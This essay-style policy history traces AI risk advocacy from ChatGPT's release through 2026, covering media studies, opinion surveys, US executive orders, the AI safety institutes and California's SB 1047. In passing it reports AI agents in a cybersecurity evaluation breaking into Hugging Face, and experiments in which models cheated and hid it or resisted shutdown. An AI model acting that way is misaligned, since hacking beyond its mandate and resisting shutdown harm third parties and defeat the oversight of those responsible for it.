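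The White House called in the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, later told the Associated Press that President Biden was as impressed and alarmed as anyone. Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, heard about voice cloning, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. The advocates' warnings had already reached the White House briefing room on 30 March, when a Fox News reporter read out Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction in *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die. Some people laughed, and the press secretary pointed to what the administration was already doing about AI.

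These accounts favour the attention claim, but they probably understate the advocates' part. Politicians like to name things that voters have seen for themselves. A senator's speech wouldn't mention the hour someone had spent briefing the senator's staff, so this kind of quiet influence would not show up in the evidence.

### How the news changed

The most detailed before-and-after comparison of news coverage is a Swedish study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). It covers 5,846 articles that mention AI, published by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, which is a little over sixfold, although the abstract describes the increase as tenfold.

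Software then labelled the situations described in the sentences about AI, such as a warning, a theft or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label connected to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of these articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377, an increase of 327. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the 842 articles would still have included about 317 of them, or 267 more than before. So the extra volume alone would have produced about four fifths of the growth.

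ChatGPT and the advocates could each affect both the volume of coverage and its emphasis, so the four fifths cannot simply be credited to ChatGPT and the remainder to the advocates. For example, a letter that gets three hundred newspapers to write about AI adds to the volume, and a chatbot that threatens a professor changes the emphasis. The later six months also include the pause letter, Hinton's departure, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish cause, although they consider the surge in volume almost certainly due to ChatGPT. They have one good reason to think so, since between half and three quarters of the later articles at most of the sites mention ChatGPT by name.

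Two annotators also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in schools. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences for one annotator and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. This category probably includes warnings about extinction, along with a good deal of vague unease.

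The term "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, appeared in 15 articles before the release and 100 after it. The number of articles rose nearly sevenfold, but their share of AI coverage stayed at about 1.9%. This is consistent with ChatGPT enlarging the audience for everything to do with AI, including the advocates' subject. It is evidence against the view that the pause letter turned the press toward superintelligence, but the evidence is weak because an article can discuss extinction without using the term, and the letter came out two thirds of the way through the later period.

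### Before the pause letter

Media attention to AI surged before the advocates' campaign began, as we would expect if ChatGPT was sufficient for mass attention. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, counted headlines about AI and ChatGPT in 100 popular outlets, most of them American or European. The number approximately doubled each month, from 748 in December 2022 to 2,716 in February 2023. A letter published at the end of March could not have caused this growth.

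The headlines were mainly about competition between companies. After duplicates and irrelevant items were removed, "Google" appeared 476 times, "Microsoft" 441 times and "stock" 396 times, compared with 172 for "job" and 52 for "ethic." In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a larger collection of 24,827 articles on language models, published from January 2018 to November 2023. They found that coverage jumped around both major AI developments and policy discussions. About an eighth of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, so some of the publicity came from the companies themselves. Because coverage also rose around policy discussions, advocates may have added to the attention later in 2023, but they could hardly have started it.

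Scepticism about the product also grew without a campaign. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million people, from the day of its release to 1 February 2023, before both Bing's threats and the pause letter. The conversation became more critical during this period, mainly because the people who joined later were more sceptical. The early enthusiasts did not change their minds much. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to join early and like ChatGPT, while people who wrote for a living joined later and liked it less, presumably because it threatened their work.

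This early public hostility to AI came from economic interest, so some popular dislike of AI would probably have developed in 2023 even if every advocate had stayed silent. But that dislike would have been about wages and copying, and a writer who fears for her job does not necessarily care whether a lab tests its models for dangerous abilities.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read the opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. The number rose sharply from January 2023, and most of the increase concerned near-term problems such as bias and lost jobs. Of the 74 pieces, 31 were about short-term risks, only 11 were about long-term or existential risks, and 32 did not center on an argument about risk.

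Academics wrote or co-wrote 10 of those 11, and the other came from industry. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of them, and one mathematician accounted for four. One of the 11 accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. *Göteborgs-Posten* printed it on 18 February 2023, more than five weeks before the pause letter, and six days later ran a piece arguing that scare stories about AI hid the real problems. (Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind the study, had co-written the second piece, so a colleague classified it.) The quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms had reached a Gothenburg newspaper before the letter made it famous elsewhere. This evidence comes from a small number of articles in one country, but it fits the larger studies. ChatGPT got editors interested in AI, and the few people who already had an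 argument about extinction got some of the space.

ChatGPT was enough to draw mass attention to AI. Attention to extinction in particular is harder to explain without the advocates, because someone had to connect an essay-writing chatbot to that risk. If the advocates had all kept quiet after November 2022, Hinton might still have spoken up, and reporters would have found Altman's old warnings. But there would presumably have been less to read on the subject, and much less agreement among famous scientists to report.

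### Public concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the results with exact dates.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
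| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The wording was slightly different in 2021. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, concern had hardly changed. It then rose by 14 percentage points in less than eight months, a period that includes every later event in the timeline above, so the survey can't separate the effect of the products from that of the advocacy. At most, the December result suggests that the release itself didn't alarm people and that they became worried as they used chatbots, read about them or heard the warnings.

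Concern about AI barely changed in the three years after August 2023, even though models became far more capable and advocates published books, held protests and campaigned for laws. This is hard to reconcile with the view that concern follows either capabilities or advocacy. Most people may have formed a general attitude to AI in the first half of 2023 and kept it, as Druckman and Bolsen's experiments on new technologies would suggest. If so, the months after ChatGPT's release were when a way of framing AI could have a lasting effect, and being ready for them mattered more than starting in 2016.

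Changes in different age groups also partly cancel out in the steady total. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Of the adults under 30, 73% now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. These figures don't measure public attention directly, since a person can worry about AI but rarely read about it.

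### The dispute over credit

People who talk to politicians disagree about what made politicians receptive. In June 2025, MIRI president Nate Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that advocates, especially in Washington, should say plainly what they believe. He described a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that AI would improve itself and wipe people out, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

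Soares's other evidence was the reception of his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. Soares also reported that most famous people they emailed without an introduction did not answer, and that most elected officials declined to comment publicly, though some praised the book in private.

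Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, was unconvinced. He said in the discussion under the post that the Overton window in Washington had shifted "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better," and that officials had become more receptive and more willing to admit it. Soares accepted that this effect was somewhat real but gave three reasons for thinking Shlegeris exaggerated it.

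Soares began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their reaction was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. The dinner took place in late 2024, before OpenAI released o3 and before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled officials in Washington with a cheap and capable rival model. He agreed that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek, but said that officials had already been receptive enough to shock onlookers. He also thought that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or resisting shutdown in experiments, had persuaded people at least as much as the models' general progress. Finally, he credited the advocates, especially the blunt ones, who had spent two years taking such demonstrations and arguments to members of Congress.

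The timing is good evidence that officials did not need the models of 2025 to reach their views. It doesn't show what they would have thought without ChatGPT, because by the summer of 2023 they had seen GPT-4 and probably read the extinction statement. The point about cheating models supports both sides, because the stories required capable models, but many of the experiments exist because safety researchers ran them. The official at the dinner had reached his view before the advocates at the table dared to express theirs, but someone may have briefed him earlier, or he may have read the news.

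Soares reported in a footnote that the endorsements had surprised a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI bill. The friend cautioned that they showed only that blunt speech worked in 2025, and that it might not have worked in 2023. This caution applies even more to 2016. Bostrom and Musk were quite blunt.

In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), Holly Elmore complained instead that people forget how impossible a successful cause once looked. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. When she started organizing it in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was practically impossible. They granted that the idea had polled well after the pause letter, but said that the public did not consider the issue important and that extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement.

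About three years later, she could quote Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, calling the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority. The White House had also used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which she counted as a partial pause. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had wanted to let companies build freely, had just shared an article calling for an immediate stop to AI development if the companies' own warnings were true.

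Elmore shows that the Berkeley experts were bad at predicting what would become acceptable to say in public, and such predictions were one of the main reasons for staying quiet. But her examples do not show why things changed, since Romney and Sacks had seen the same three years of new models as everyone else. If Shlegeris is right, the experts misjudged the speed of AI progress and its political effects, and advocacy was unnecessary. If Soares and Elmore are right, somebody had to make the case repeatedly before the models made it look obvious. The available evidence fits a mixture in which the models did most to make AI risk acceptable to discuss and advocates influenced what people then said about it, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

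### Was ChatGPT really exogenous?

People worried about AI risk helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, and they also contributed research used in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and further training adjusts the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, was the lead author of an influential 2017 paper on the method. He and his colleagues wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are too complicated to write down.

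In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended RLHF research in a LessWrong post called *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF had not mattered much to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He added that holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made the shock more abrupt when they found out.

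Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that it mattered more that ChatGPT talked directly to ordinary users and was easy for anyone to try. He added that people had not noticed how much the models had improved since 2020. He expected that a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

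Christiano's explanation seems better, at least for public attention. Closely related models were already available to developers before November 2022, but the public ignored them because using them took some technical knowledge. Google's unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, made headlines in June 2022 when an engineer said it was sentient, but this did not lead to a comparable rise in attention. The decisive step was apparently putting a decent chatbot on a free web page, which was a business decision. Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe the launch as a carefully staged media event. OpenAI did choose the timing, but this description overstates its staff's foresight, since the response surprised them.

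Several rivals could have made the same choice within a year or so. The safety field may therefore have influenced when the surge came and which company profited from it, but probably not whether it came. Other LessWrong users disagreed about whether the surge was good. One agreed that ChatGPT had made people more aware of AI risk, but thought the harm from the investment it attracted outweighed that benefit. Another doubted that public concern could have come without the hype and investment, and preferred to have all three early, while there was more time to act.

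ChatGPT therefore did not result from the advocates' publicity after 2017, although their field contributed to it. Someone defending the quiet years needs only the first point, because no decision about press releases in 2018 would have stopped OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. But the claim that ChatGPT would have come out "whatever advocates did" is false if it covers founding companies and inventing training methods as well as talking to reporters.

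### A second shock in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 25 July, Chris Leong wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists, that the incident had "blown the Overton Window right open." He warned that this opening might not last, noting that the one after ChatGPT had not. One person replied that the break-in was the first AI development his mother had heard of, and that a friend outside the movement had messaged him about it.

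The mother who had missed ChatGPT is only one person. There is no count of headlines for July 2026 to compare with those for early 2023, and Pew's latest survey ended a few weeks before the break-in. If the earlier opening closed, as Leong claims, it was because politicians became less willing to act on public concern, which Pew's figures show stayed level after August 2023.

ChatGPT was a product that people enjoyed, and advocates had to explain why something so useful was a step toward something dangerous. The break-in was much closer to the frightening demonstration they had lacked in 2014, and the basic story, that a company could not control its own powerful systems, needed little explanation. Even so, another forum member reported that Reddit users would support almost any rule against data centers but treated anyone who believed the story of the break-in as a shill for AI marketing.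 Public hostility to AI companies can evidently make people less willing to believe that the companies' products are dangerous.

The break-in was another event that raised public attention without advocates causing it, but this time they were better placed to explain what had happened. METR, an independent evaluation group that grew out of a nonprofit Christiano had founded, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In Congress, Ted Lieu, who had asked for an AI agency eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, now had a Republican partner, Nathaniel Moran, and a proposal called the AI Kill Switch Act.

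## Expert-led government work after ChatGPT: the 2023 US executive order and the AI safety institutes

Quiet work on AI risk continued after ChatGPT. Within a year of the release, the US president signed an executive order that required companies to report on their largest training runs, and the British government set up a team to test new models for dangerous abilities. Experts and officials worked out most of the details with little public involvement. But they did this in the same months as the pause letter and the extinction statement, so we can't tell from these cases what officials would have done if every advocate had kept silent. The cases are more useful for studying what happens to expert work once its subject has become political.

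### Who prepared the order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Senior officials had been meeting on AI policy two or three times a week since the spring, according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. A member of the government's AI advisory committee spoke of a "wake-up call" after ChatGPT. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that the Cabinet and the president's science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and that Biden himself questioned technology executives and civil society groups.

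Many people besides AI risk advocates contributed to the order. Biden asked Barack Obama for help in June. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* describes Obama joining conversations with the White House chief of staff and his deputy. Labor and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, pressed the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing. The final order covered privacy, workers' rights and labels for AI-generated content as well as catastrophic risk.

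Their clearest influence on the order's text came through RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s. A LessWrong commenter had cited its president, Jason Matheny, as someone with better things to do than publicity. About a week before the signing, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action," according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Politico later reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section on safety. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

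Little of the executive order's substance was secret, but the public did not know who had helped to write it. Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, and a critic later complained that the order included all six.

### How the reporting rule worked

Section 4.2 of the order required reporting on what it called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to introduce this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023).

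Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected them. They also had to report who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how they guarded the weights against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Self-replication was the closest the rule came to the loss of control that Bostrom had written about.

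The rule applied at first to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and considerably longer in practice. GPT-4 was probably below the threshold, so the rule mainly covered models that did not exist yet.

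A company with alarming test results had to report them but did not need permission to release the model. The order also required the Commerce Department to replace these provisional thresholds with its own and update them regularly. Computing power is only a rough sign of what a model can do, and officials expected to revise the thresholds as they learned more. A department can make such adjustments fairly easily, though a campaign would find them difficult to explain.

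### The fellows become news

In October 2023, a few weeks before the signing, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes the report. Three senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, were helping Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, and each had a funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had quoted Altman's old warning back to him in May, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

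The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in government. Critics said the fellows drew attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. One critic, the researcher Deborah Raji, argued that licensing AI developers would entrench the few firms able to comply, an early version of the regulatory capture accusation.

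Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the fellowship belonged to a separate organization, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article in a right-wing magazine, includes his explanation that Horizon had at first run the programme as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, until it could pay fellows itself. Levine denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing them. His reply answers the charge that a donor was directing congressional staff, but not the milder charge that a donor with a definite view of AI had paid for people likely to share it, which was more or less the purpose of quiet work.

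The programme continued after the exposure. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page for prospective donors, says that every fellow who finished stayed in policy or public service. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $10.5 million in the month of the order, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025.

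But the coverage gave opponents names and funding figures to cite. In September 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent a letter demanding that Matheny list every RAND employee who had worked on the order, and inviting whistleblowers to contact his office (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter, which repeatedly cites Politico, lists RAND's money from Open Philanthropy, Matheny's seat on Horizon's board and his place on the trust that oversees Anthropic. Cruz presented the order as a continuation of the Biden administration's "censorship" of social media, and complained of "woke AI 'safety' standards."

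Cruz hardly mentioned what the reporting rule would cost. He tied AI safety to a dispute over political speech that Republican voters already knew, though a rule about pathogens and software flaws has little to do with political speech. He could have made this argument even if advocates had explained the rule to the public first, because the order also dealt with discrimination and misleading content, and Vice President Kamala Harris had herself named disinformation among the great threats from AI.

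### Repeal, and a partial return

A RAND paper warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. The Republican platform promised that July to repeal the order. Congress had passed nothing more permanent by 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump took office and repealed it the same day. Three days later he signed another order, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, directed officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced models.

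In June 2026, after companies had built models with strong hacking abilities, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The two orders compare as follows.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' part | Compulsory reporting | Voluntary cooperation |
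| Which models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, until officials set another test | Those with advanced hacking abilities, as judged by the director of the National Security Agency |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and the companies' own test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
| Permission to release | Not required | Not required, and the text rules out using it to create a licence |

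The later order gives the government more in one respect, since access to a model is more useful than a company's account of it, but a company can decline to give that access. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, leaves the key threshold to a classified testing process. An earlier outline would have allowed the government 90 days, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the delay and the softer language supported a common view that technology executives could hold up White House policy. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but the White House had still not published it by September, according to CBS News in *White House framework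 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Experts did this work with very little publicity, and industry benefited from it, much as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. The idea of the government examining models before release also outlived the order that Republicans had attacked, although the compulsory part did not come back.

### The two institutes

The British institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. That same month, the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI." Sunak appointed him chair of the taskforce two months later despite this public advocacy. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February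 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

By 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and hiring talented people despite paying less than companies do. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. In one recent set of tests, the institute found that the best models with downloadable weights matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. This matters for policy because nobody can recall a downloadable model once it is released.

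The institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that its access to unreleased models had been under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow louder. The institute could join those calls more easily if it relied less on goodwill.

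The American institute has had a harder time. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST in late 2023, and Congress provided $10 million for its first year. Paul Christiano, whose research on human feedback had contributed to ChatGPT, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. That August, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agreements did not cover every frontier company, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

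In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The center has fared poorly. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, calls it "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. *AP sources* (2026), the version published by PBS News, adds that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Trump's June order gave the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies. Daniel Remler, quoted by CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, called it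 "a mystery" that the center was not among the leads.

The center has kept working. In October it was the government partner for a Scale AI benchmark that helps agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, as FedScoop described in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its position may also become more secure. In June a House committee advanced a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

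### Why the institutes outlasted the order

Trump could cancel Biden's order with a signature, and he had promised his voters that he would. The institute survived the repeal partly because the text of the order had not created it. Closing it would also have meant losing specialists whom the government might soon want, as it did once models became good at hacking.

The institutes were also easy for companies to accept. A company could refuse to give them access, and if it agreed, it got free testing by people with security clearances. The reporting rule also added little work, since the companies already ran most of the tests, but it was compulsory. It might have been the first step toward a compulsory licence, so a company or politician who feared licensing had a reason to oppose the rule.

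Both governments also dropped the word "safety," which Cruz had put in scornful quotation marks, and shifted their focus toward the risks of cyberattacks and weapons, which worry politicians of all parties. The change was probably worthwhile, at least in Britain, though some advocates see it as a retreat. The British institute kept its staff and continued testing, and the work that ministers gave up was mostly not about catastrophic risk.

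Biden's order was compulsory, associated with one party and easy to cancel in one step, and there are too few other cases to rank these explanations. Comparing the American and British institutes helps a little. Both relied on voluntary access and changed their names, but only the American one lost its leader and its publications. Voluntary methods may help an institute survive without being enough to keep it strong. The British institute also had the advantage that neither party had campaigned against it, since a Conservative government created it and a Labour one inherited it.

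### Secrecy, opposition and the details

The claim that quiet work became impossible after ChatGPT can mean three things, which did not happen together: that advocates could no longer work in secret, that they could no longer work without opposition, or that experts could no longer settle details among themselves.

Secrecy was the first part of the quiet approach to end, in October 2023, but advocates did not need it much. Karnofsky had published his reasons in 2016, RAND had testified in public, and the fellows kept working after their funding became widely known. Exposure still did lasting damage. Anton Leicht's 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* describes how senior officials in the Trump administration watched where AI safety money came from and readily dismissed advice they could link to the field's main funders. An openly declared network would have given them less to uncover,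 though they might have disliked it just as much.

Opposition began in 2024, with the Republican platform and Cruz's letter. This partly supports the defence of the quiet years, since a measure that experts had quietly prepared still met organized opposition. But the opposition came mainly from politicians and targeted the advocates by name. Major AI companies did not lead the attack, and the order built on voluntary safety commitments they had already made to the White House. The strong version of the opposition claim rests on business interests, so this case supports it less than the order's repeal suggests.

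Specialists' ability to settle details has lasted longest. They chose the 10^26 threshold in 2023, and officials chose a test of hacking ability in 2026, when AI was far more prominent. Hardly any voter has an opinion on either. But the mix of specialists changed. In 2023 they included people who worried about models copying themselves, while in 2026 the security agencies and the companies led the work.

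### Leicht and Alfour on what to do next

In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht advises protecting that ability for as long as possible. He argues that once an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, policy on it follows the general public mood more than the merits. If unemployment rises, voters will blame AI whether or not it is responsible, and politicians will fit AI into the arguments they already make. He accepts this for subjects such as lost jobs, where nothing large will happen without public pressure, and advises people to prepare good proposals in advance. He wants to keep frontier safety and international treaties away from public attention, because a slightly wrong rule in those areas can do more harm than no rule. For example, a clumsy rule on releasing models might lead companies to use their best ones only internally, where the public has less influence over them.

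He does not think anyone can keep AI a quiet issue for good, but he claims that "you can delay and hasten, you can anchor and nudge." Politicians often decide which issues become prominent, and advocates and companies both spend money on politics. If the two groups agreed, they could encourage candidates to talk about something else for a while and use the time to reach a compromise.

The history of the threshold supports one point in his 2025 essay, that a movement built around a fixed computing limit, or around a pause at the level of GPT-4, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand within a couple of years. Biden's order avoided this problem by letting officials change the threshold, and Trump's used a different measure altogether.

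Leicht himself raises the democratic objection that his proposal would delay the public's say on something that may affect everyone, and he writes that this keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and that voters can then judge what they did. He would give them until at least the next presidential election. This is a fair account of representative government, but voters can only judge a record they can see. A classified threshold, an unpublished framework and a testing center that no longer publishes its research would leave them little to judge.

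The plan also needs companies to compromise without being forced to. Leicht acknowledges that advocates who see only resistance have a rational reason to go public, and he warns companies that refusing a deal now will bring harsher rules later. He thinks the advocates are well funded and well placed enough to bargain, but the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 is some evidence that they are not, or at least were not in June 2026.

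Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction, or what would prevent it. He thinks policy organizations mistakenly treat persuasion as the obstacle, so they worry about respectability and talk about milder subjects. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step because politicians don't want to die either. The hard parts are getting their attention, informing them and finding something each of them can do. He accuses the AI safety field of finding clever alternatives to plain speech for a decade, and says it is ten years late as a result.

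His evidence is ControlAI's work in Britain. In little more than a year, it briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one of them partly about a moratorium on superintelligence. Policy experts had told ControlAI beforehand that politicians would not be receptive to these messages.

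By the count of one critic in the comments, only 35 of the 112 were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He searched for what five of the 35 had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence, and for the others he found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualized images and data centers. For comparison, 33 members had signed a motion about the mental health risks of chatbots that February. Another commenter argued that information may be enough to get politicians to sign a vague statement, but that they have to accept the whole argument to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money.

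Alfour replied that he was showing the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to, and he is right about that. Soares's dinner with the official who was more worried than his guests also suggests the experts were wrong. But 35 signatures are weak evidence that the politicians' support is worth much. Better evidence would be members who spend time on the issue without prompting, or who vote for a binding rule against their party's wishes.

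Leicht and Alfour disagree less about publicity than their essays suggest. Briefing lawmakers one at a time is quiet work by most definitions, even if the briefing is about extinction and ends with a request for a public signature. An adviser can be blunt in private, and RAND's experts could have told the White House exactly what they feared without any publicity. Many advocates before 2022 avoided both publicity and bluntness, and ControlAI's results suggest that they were more cautious than necessary, at least in private meetings.

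## Two California bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, got two bills on frontier AI models through the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Wiener had many of the same allies both times, and several of the same trade associations opposed both bills, but SB 53 required much less of companies. Comparing the two is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether advocates' choices can change the opposition they face.

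### What each bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million to train such a model further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The "critical harms" it addressed included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

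Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, add a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the plan and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Companies renting out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

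SB 1047 did not require companies to get a licence, but a court could decide afterwards that a company had not taken reasonable care. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek damages and a penalty. The penalty was limited to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

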